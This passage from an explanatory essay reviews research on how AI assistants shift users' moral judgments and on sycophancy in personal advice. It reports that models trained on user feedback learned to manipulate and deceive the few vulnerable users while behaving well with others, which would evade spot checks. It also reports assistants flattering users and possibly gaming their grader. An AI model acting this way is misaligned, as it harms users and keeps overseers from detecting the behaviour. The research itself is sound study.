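where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, the user's cognitive states are likely to develop differently with the system than without it. Applied to each user separately, this definition would register the changes that a 500/500 split conceals.

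In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the experience at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that shows them at every step earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

This is positive whenever $H$ is greater than 2, so a system trained to maximise Bob's ratings at each moment will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who can change once and cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step from the changed user and plans far enough ahead, it has an incentive to change them. It gives up reward once to make the change, then gains reward at every later step.

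Making a system plan less far ahead does not always help. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and a system has to look further ahead to learn that it loses the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight goals that a developer might give a system, and found a weakness in each.

| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's ratings at each moment | It can pay to make users easier to please |
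| The user's rating of everything at the end | Objections from earlier selves do not count |
| Ratings by the user's initial standards | It can hold users to views they would have outgrown |
| Ratings by the standards users would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping users improve on those standards, and can still influence them badly |
| Ratings at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
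| The next rating only | Influence that pays off at once remains attractive |
| Ratings by one standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the standard |
| Only what every possible self prefers to inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Their main result is that each goal either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They liken ordinary training on human preferences to the second goal, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery or an authoritative tone can raise a model's ratings. Collecting new ratings may not solve the problem either, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the developer that he wants more conspiracy theories.

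Most people would side with the original Bob, but the mathematics doesn't justify that choice. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads his first evening at a choir and then loves singing, and many people would be glad someone had pushed him to go. Carroll and colleagues make this point themselves. Their model shows where a developer has to make a value judgment, but it can't determine what that judgment should be.

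These deliberately simple examples prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show how common they are. In experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Real users may differ from simulated ones, though, and developers can combine user feedback with other kinds of training.

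Kanwal and Tran object that the last goal in the table would often lead to inaction, and they propose limiting influence instead of avoiding it. One limit is that a person should endorse the whole course of events in hindsight. Bob the conspiracy theorist might pass that test, so it is not enough by itself. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in a person's values to be coherent, grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation. Someone still has to decide how much change to tolerate, and reasonable people might set very different limits for a therapy chatbot and an assistant that discusses conscription.

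### One assistant and millions of users

Human advisers also steer people, but in different directions. Suppose a million people are evenly split on conscription, and 1,000 advisers each talk to 1,000 of them. Each adviser shifts the split in their group by 30 points, with an even chance of either direction. The shifts would nearly cancel, usually leaving the overall split within two points of 50/50. If all million people instead consulted one assistant that shifted opinion by 30 points toward one side, 300,000 more people would end up on that side.

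The example exaggerates the difference. Human advisers read the same newspapers and attend the same schools, so their leanings partly coincide. An assistant may also give different answers to different people, and many people will ask a friend as well. But training can make an assistant's answers more uniform than the opinions of the people who rated them. For example, when raters split 60/40 between two replies, the assistant can end up giving one of them 98% of the time. Using several assistants would widen the range of advice only if they leaned in different directions.

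Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examined the long-term effects with equations and simulations. In their basic model, everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values from past behaviour and pulls them back towards what it has learned. The main danger is then that people stop changing. When social conditions shift steadily, the equations imply that a person's values lag behind by an amount proportional to

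$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its picture of the user. If the pull is five times the learning rate, people lag six times as far behind as they would without an assistant.

Personal assistants of this kind do not by themselves make people more alike, since each one pulls its user towards that user's own past. In another version of the model, Tomašev and colleagues add values chosen by the developer that pull on everyone, which weakens the differences between communities even if people have little influence on one another. In an invented example, local conditions draw one community to +1 on an issue and another to −1, while the developer's values are at 0. If the two pulls are equally strong, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart.

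These results come from a model, not from observations of real users. The model also assumes that each social environment has an optimal set of values, which people can lag behind. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. For a question such as conscription, there is no agreement on what the optimum is. The finding about developer-chosen values depends less on this assumption, because pulling communities toward the same values brings them closer together whether or not their original values suited them.

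Some evidence of narrowing comes from other fields. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less diverse. Moral and political views might respond differently, since families, religions and parties often keep people's views stable.

Few people would object if assistants narrowed the range of moral views by eliminating support for slavery. On open questions, though, narrowing makes it harder for people to discover a shared mistake, even if moral realism is true. Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to judge independently, so if a million voters have consulted the same assistant about conscription, their agreement may be little better as evidence than the assistant's opinion alone.

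## What experiments show about changed conclusions

The 30-point shifts in the conscription example are hypothetical, but since late 2022 researchers have measured real shifts in people's views in randomised experiments. In most of these, the researchers told the chatbot which side to argue for or chose which of its answers people would see, so the results are better evidence of how an assistant can change people's views than of how ordinary assistants do.

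### Early evidence from the trolley problem

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They kept three answers on each side and showed each of 1,851 US residents one of the six, along with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

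People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it in both versions. In the bridge version, where people usually refuse to push the stranger, the advice reversed the majority view. It made little difference whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, so many people must have underestimated its effect.

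The experiment had no group without advice, so it measured the difference between the effects of two opposite pieces of advice, not the effect of either one alone. Krügel and colleagues also analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and what it had recommended, an exclusion they had planned in advance. People who remember advice probably paid attention to it, so the effect on all 1,851 participants may have been smaller.

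Later experiments found that people can distrust an AI adviser and still follow its advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the AI's advice persuaded them just as much. In another of their experiments, a chatbot defended its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, although absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries.

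In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two follow-up studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. However, decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

### A chatbot for rules and a chatbot for consequences

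In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested conversations instead of single answers. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One argued from deontology, the view that people must obey moral rules whatever the benefits of breaking them, and the other argued from utilitarianism. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and gave their own verdict after each discussion. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after the discussions, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

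The researchers used a method called process dissociation to give each person two separate scores, one for concern about rules and one for concern about consequences. Counting how often people approved of causing harm for a good result would have put the two at opposite ends of one scale, and someone who cared a lot about both would have looked the same as someone who cared about neither.

In ten of the dilemmas, called incongruent, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so rules and consequences favored opposite choices. For example, the act might be torturing a suspect to find a bomb that would kill many people. The other ten, called congruent, described similar harmful acts with much smaller benefits, such as torturing a suspect to find a bomb that would only spray paint. Both moral theories reject these acts.

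The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability $U$. If they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability $D$, and otherwise they accept the harm. This gives

$$P(\text{reject harm}\mid\text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject harm}\mid\text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $U$, the utilitarian score. Dividing the second line by $1-U$ then gives $D$, the deontological score.

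Suppose Ana rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and four of the ten incongruent ones. Her $U$ is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, and her $D$ is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. Ben rejects the harm in five congruent dilemmas and four incongruent ones, so his $U$ is 0.1 and his $D$ is about 0.44. They gave the same number of utilitarian answers when the theories conflicted, but Ana cares much more than Ben about both rules and consequences. $D$ can't be calculated for someone who judges only by consequences, because its denominator, $1-U$, is then zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such person.

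The table gives their results as standardised scores, where 0 is roughly the average across all three sessions and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot and score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules chatbot: deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules chatbot: utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences chatbot: deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
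| Consequences chatbot: utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Psychologists often measure the gap between two groups with Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Immediately after the discussions, d was 0.90 for deontological scores and 0.98 for utilitarian ones. Two weeks later, the values were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means about 82% of the rules group scored above the other group's average, and 0.53 means about 70% did.

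These are large effects for a single session, and practice cannot explain them, since both groups judged the same dilemmas equally often. It is less clear whether people internalised the arguments, as Lyu and colleagues believe, because the final session reused dilemmas people had already discussed. Someone who remembered deciding that the torture was wrong could repeat that verdict without having become more deontological in general. New dilemmas would have distinguished these explanations. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer, because only the decline in deontological scores was statistically significant. However, the two declines were similar (0.23 and 0.16), so the apparent difference in durability may be due to chance.

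### From dilemmas to policies

In a second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether these discussions also affected views the chatbots had never mentioned. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the rules chatbot, discuss them with the consequences chatbot, or judge them alone. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with 11 policies their local government might introduce and how likely they were to vote for each one. The policies included abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, the death penalty and compulsory military service.

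Each chatbot again moved people towards its own theory. Compared with the group that judged alone, the rules group had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77) and lower utilitarian scores (d = −0.75), and the consequences group had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67).

The policy results are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying two estimates. For military service, the rules chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.63, and each extra point of score was associated with about 0.38 points less agreement with compulsory service on the seven-point scale, giving an indirect effect of −0.24. Across the 11 policies, this chatbot's indirect effects on agreement ranged from −0.20 for the death penalty to −0.52 for abortion freedom, and all but the death penalty effect were statistically significant. Its indirect effects on voting were significant for all 11. The consequences chatbot had no significant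 indirect effect on any policy.

The indirect effect of −0.24 estimates only the change in support for military service that came through deontological scores. The total difference in average support between the rules group and the group without a chatbot could be larger or smaller, because the chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores, which might have changed support in either direction. Only the first link, from the chatbot to deontological scores, comes from random assignment. People with higher deontological scores may have opposed military service for some other reason, such as their religion or age. Some of the estimates are also barely distinguishable from zero. For example, the 95% confidence interval for voting on military service runs from −0.47 to −0.001.

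The direction of the effects is also puzzling. People with stronger deontological leanings were less favourable to both the death penalty and legal abortion, and to both gun restrictions and government surveillance. Lyu and colleagues argue that deontological thinking makes people wary of actively causing harm, so they prefer to leave existing policies alone. But people score high on deontology by rejecting proposed acts, and every policy in the study was a proposal to do something new. The rules chatbot may have made people more inclined to say no in general. Including some proposals to keep an existing policy would have helped test this.

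### Ratings pushed towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports lasting shifts after five-minute conversations. The researchers recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

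After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and, without saying so, tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

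Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The averages for raised ratings cover only 26 people, because the other 21 had not rated any of the discussed acts below 5. Average ratings changed little after the neutral chats.

A serious weakness of this design is that regression to the mean could produce the same pattern as persuasion. People's ratings vary from day to day, so an unusually high rating will probably be lower next time and an unusually low one higher, even without any attempt to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression would have moved them in the same direction. The neutral chats don't rule this out, because they followed a mixture of high and low ratings, and the average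 could have stayed the same even if the high ones had drifted down and the low ones up.

The researchers' overall measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. A rating that drifted from 7 to 6 by chance would count as a success of 14% after a persuasive conversation, but as −14% after a neutral chat. Regression would therefore raise the average in the persuasion condition, while its effects would tend to cancel out in the neutral condition.

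The researchers reply to this objection in a supplement. They split the neutral-chat ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each set with the ratings the chatbot had pushed. Right after the conversations, only the pushed ratings had changed. This supports an immediate effect in both directions, since people in both conditions had the same few minutes to forget their first rating.

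The reply is much weaker for the lasting effect. Between the second and third ratings, the high neutral-chat ratings fell significantly, while the lowered ratings held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion had lasted. But high ratings also fell within two weeks without any persuasion, so part of the gap had closed. To measure the remaining gap, the researchers would need to compare the total change from the first rating to the third in both sets, but they do not report that comparison. For low ratings, the comparison between the second and third ratings was not significant.

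Some of the reported effect sizes also seem to be wrong. The main test of immediate persuasion gives a t statistic of 3.514 with 51 people, which implies a d of about 0.49, but the article reports 0.181. For the two-week increase in strictness, the abstract gives a d of 2.069 and the results section gives 2.269. The researchers say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the published averages and standard deviations give a d of about 0.95 for the increase in strictness at both times. None of the changes between the second and third ratings was significant.

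People rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. But participants could have noticed that the persuasive chatbot kept raising points on one side and still found it no more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers could have asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

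The study by Lyu and colleagues avoids the regression problem because it assigned people to chatbots at random, regardless of their earlier scores. Regression would have affected both groups alike, so it can't explain why they moved towards different theories. The Hong Kong experiment could have avoided the problem too by choosing the direction of every push at random.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

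People also change their minds after talking to friends and campaigners, so it matters how AI compares. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, and the conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the issues in advance and win up to £1,000.

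| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The shifts are on a 0–100 scale of agreement with the policy. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

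Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It sent messages of almost 300 words within a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and persuaders who made more such claims generally changed more minds.

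The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the other person felt their partner had made things up. An AI could therefore gain influence by making more claims, true or not. An ordinary assistant can write just as quickly, but might use the extra space to present both sides.

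People's choices changed as well as their stated opinions. In a fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The moral shifts that other researchers measured after two weeks might fade in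 the same way. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### How often people follow personal advice

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the question, but in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, people brought questions about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers varied whether the chatbot had safety instructions, specific advice to give and information about the user, but did not tell it to push people towards a particular decision.

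Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. These figures do not measure the chatbot's influence, because someone who was already planning to see a doctor and was advised to see one would count as having followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice from their conversation. The difference of 16 percentage points is hard to interpret because the two groups had discussed different things, and advice to try a new recipe is easier to follow than advice to confront a manager.

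The effect of personal information is clearer because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots with or without it. When the chatbot had details about the user, such as their answers to earlier questions, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The personalised chatbots gave about as much advice as the others, so having more suggestions to choose from probably does not explain the increase. Nobody checked whether people had done what they reported.

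Following the advice brought no clear benefit. The personal conversations lowered well-being compared with the hobby ones, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A general measure of well-being may be too crude to detect whether someone made a good decision about a job or a relationship, though, and many such decisions take longer than three weeks to show results. The advice was mostly safe, and even without the researchers' filter, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen a potentially harmful message.

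### What ordinary assistants do by default

These experiments show that a chatbot instructed to argue for one side can change people's moral and political judgments, but not how much ordinary assistants do this by default. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to make users more utilitarian, and it may not give a verdict at all, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they let models respond freely to personal disputes.

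The trolley experiment comes closest to testing the moral advice an AI gives by default, because nobody had told ChatGPT which side to take. But Krügel and colleagues chose three answers for each side, regardless of how often ChatGPT usually favored each one. That balance largely determines the effect on a whole population. Suppose a one-sided answer moves opinion 10 points towards its side. If 60% of users get an answer for the sacrifice and 40% get one against it, overall opinion moves only 2 points towards the sacrifice. If training makes the answers more uniform, so that 98% of users get an answer for the sacrifice, it moves 9.6 points.

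The balance can also change when a developer updates a model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The finding doesn't show whether the advice affected users. But such a change could reach millions of people even if the developer didn't intend it.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views. Potter and colleagues (2024) examined how language models' political leanings influence voters, and Yousefi and Madsen (2026) examined chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. Some influence by default therefore seems likely in politics, but this does not establish how large it is or whether moral and personal advice have similar effects.

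To measure this for the care-home question, researchers could recruit families facing the decision and randomly assign them to an unmodified assistant, a different assistant, a search engine or no help. They could record what each family leaned towards beforehand, what it decided, and whether it still agreed with that decision a year later. Families' initial leanings would matter a great deal, because an assistant that tells people what they want to hear could make everyone more certain of the view they already held without changing the overall split.

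## When an assistant agrees with the user

An assistant can influence someone without changing their verdict. Suppose the person who asked "Was I wrong to skip work?" is 60% sure they did nothing wrong, but is thinking of apologising just in case. If the assistant tells them they did nothing wrong, they may become 90% sure and may not apologise. A researcher who compared only the person's verdicts before and after would record no influence.

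People often have good reason to become more confident when an adviser agrees with them. How much more confident they should become depends on how often the adviser would have said the same to someone who was in the wrong. Suppose a user is 60% confident that they did nothing wrong, and they consult an adviser that clears 95% of the people who did nothing wrong. If the adviser also clears 10% of those who did do wrong, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to about 93%. If it clears half of them, the user's confidence should rise only to about 74%. If it clears everyone, its agreement is not evidence and the user's confidence should stay at 60%. A user who believes an assistant clears a tenth of wrongdoers, when it actually clears half, will be about 19 points too confident after it clears them.

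### Sycophancy without an error

Sycophancy on a factual question means agreeing with an error. If a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the assistant agrees, a tester can show the mistake with an atlas. There may be no such error when the question is normative. An assistant that says "You did nothing wrong" may be giving the answer it would give anyone, or it may be saying what the user wants to hear. The tester can't tell which from the reply alone, and has to find out what the assistant would have said to someone who hoped for a different answer.

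Researchers have not agreed on a definition of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with checkable errors, while only 16 covered subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as leaving out the alternatives. For the same paper, 106 experts rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviours qualified. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

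A model's sycophancy ranking can reverse depending on how sycophancy is defined. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models abandon factual answers when a user objects. But it was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how models respond to requests for personal advice. A developer's claim to have reduced sycophancy therefore means little unless the developer says which kind.

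### Comparison with human verdicts

When there is no correct answer to check against, researchers can compare an assistant's reply with what people say about the same case. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Social Sycophancy*, which introduced ELEPHANT and treats sycophancy as excessive protection of the self-image a user wants to keep. They took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing ones in which the top comment blamed the writer. In one, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The commenter replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the eight models tested cleared the writer in 42% of these posts.

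*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Eleven models affirmed the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the writer. In another set of prompts, the models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions that users described, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. That last comparison includes only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected an action, and the typical model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 requests.

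The result depends on which humans the assistant is compared with. Shaoshuai Meng objects, in a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. A friend, for example, might well have forgiven the rubbish in the tree. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. They chose outsiders with no stake in the dispute, and they report similar results with paid online workers as judges.

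Even with the right judges, this method cannot distinguish flattery from leniency. An assistant that rarely blames anybody would clear many people whom the forum blamed, but it would also clear their opponents. The method also requires the judges to largely agree. If an assistant supports the daughter's decision to move her father into a care home, half of any panel might agree with it, so the method could not show whether its support was sycophantic.

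### Endorsing both sides of a quarrel

A tester can avoid relying on a human verdict about who is right by presenting the same quarrel twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls siding with both parties the clearest case of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent judgments. If the assistant tells the daughter that her brother is being unreasonable, then tells the brother that his sister is, it has contradicted itself, whatever the family ought to do.

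The contradiction is less certain when the assistant tells each sibling only "You did nothing wrong", because people can quarrel without either having done wrong. The test is also hard to run fairly. Real opponents describe a quarrel differently, so two honest accounts may justify different verdicts. If the tester instead rewrites one account from the other person's point of view, the verdict might change for reasons unrelated to flattery. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the narrator altered about a quarter of verdicts.

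Random changes of verdict should produce a different pattern from flattery. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to clear each narrator would clear both in a quarter of quarrels and blame both in another quarter. A sycophantic assistant would clear both far more often than it blamed both, but so would a lenient one, so a tester would need a third version, told by a bystander, to distinguish them. If the assistant blames the brother when a neighbour describes what he did but clears him when he describes it himself, leniency does not explain the difference.

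This test also misses sycophancy when the user has no opponent. An assistant may offer nothing but encouragement to a user who asks whether to leave a secure job to write novels, and the tester has no second party's account to submit.

### Giving way without new reasons

The third substitute is to check whether an assistant changes its answer when the user objects but gives no new reason. Kim and Flanigan's experiment with unsupported claims about expert opinion was one such test. Ye and colleagues describe a more exact version by Atwell and colleagues (2025), who count a model as sycophantic if it moves further towards the user's view than a rational agent would on the same evidence. The test does not require a correct answer, but someone has to decide how far a rational agent would move.

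That is difficult because an objection is often evidence. If the assistant suggests that the daughter share the caring with her brother and she replies "That would never work", she has given no argument, but she has known him for fifty years. An assistant that repeated its suggestion would be ignoring the better-informed party. The test also doesn't measure which answer was better. Even the most sycophantic assistant could pass, because it would agree with users from the start and never have a position to abandon.

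### Anthropic's study of Claude

Developers can also look for sycophancy in real conversations. For the study that put personal guidance at about 6% of use, Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in 37,657 of them the user asked what to do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. About 2% fitted no category, and the rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

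Anthropic had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the conversations. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly whatever the user wanted to hear. The grader rated 9% of all guidance conversations as sycophantic, compared with 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up about a third of all the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed that a partner or relative was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

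The spirituality figure is the hardest to interpret. If someone asks what a dream about their late father means they should do, an assistant that answers as if their beliefs were true may be flattering them or respecting their religion, and people would disagree about which. Anthropic doesn't say how the grader separated the two.

Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to Claude hearing only one side of the story and to users pushing back more often, in 21% of these conversations against an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if those two rates held in every domain, the extra pushback would raise the relationship figure by only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap between relationship conversations and other domains must come from something else, such as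 the one-sided accounts or a stronger effect of pushback in this domain. Part of the difference between the 18% and 9% rates also comes from the measure itself, because one of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that only if a user challenges it.

The company then wrote artificial relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and rates also fell in other domains. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy.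 Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer when the user pushed back, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

Anthropic measured its own product with its own classifier. Staff checked only a small subset of the grades, from conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude also did the grading during training, so the new models may partly have learned to write replies that Claude grades highly. An outside panel could test this by grading the same conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changes between versions, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It also says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

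### What affirmation does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had judged the writer not at fault. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took their side or one that did not.

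Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the affirmed group scored.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
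| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the results.

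People preferred the assistant that took their side. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, those who found the adviser more objective were also more affected by its agreement.

Two features of the design limit the conclusions. First, in the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right. Some participants presumably owed no apology, and a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise may have given them the better advice. Second, every participant received either affirming or disapproving replies, so the gap between the groups could come from criticism that lowered people's confidence as well as from affirmation that raised it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

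The closest thing to a replication is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which comes from an overlapping team and did include a neutral chatbot. It reports five studies with 3,075 people. The longest randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than users of the neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

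These results suggest that criticism caused a good part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found in how strongly people felt they were in the right. They aren't conclusive, because feeling certain is different from feeling in the right, and the three-week study covered habits and careers as well as conflicts. In a shorter study by the same team, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did report more confidence and clarity about what to do next.

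The preference for flattery held up better. After short conversations with all three chatbots, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

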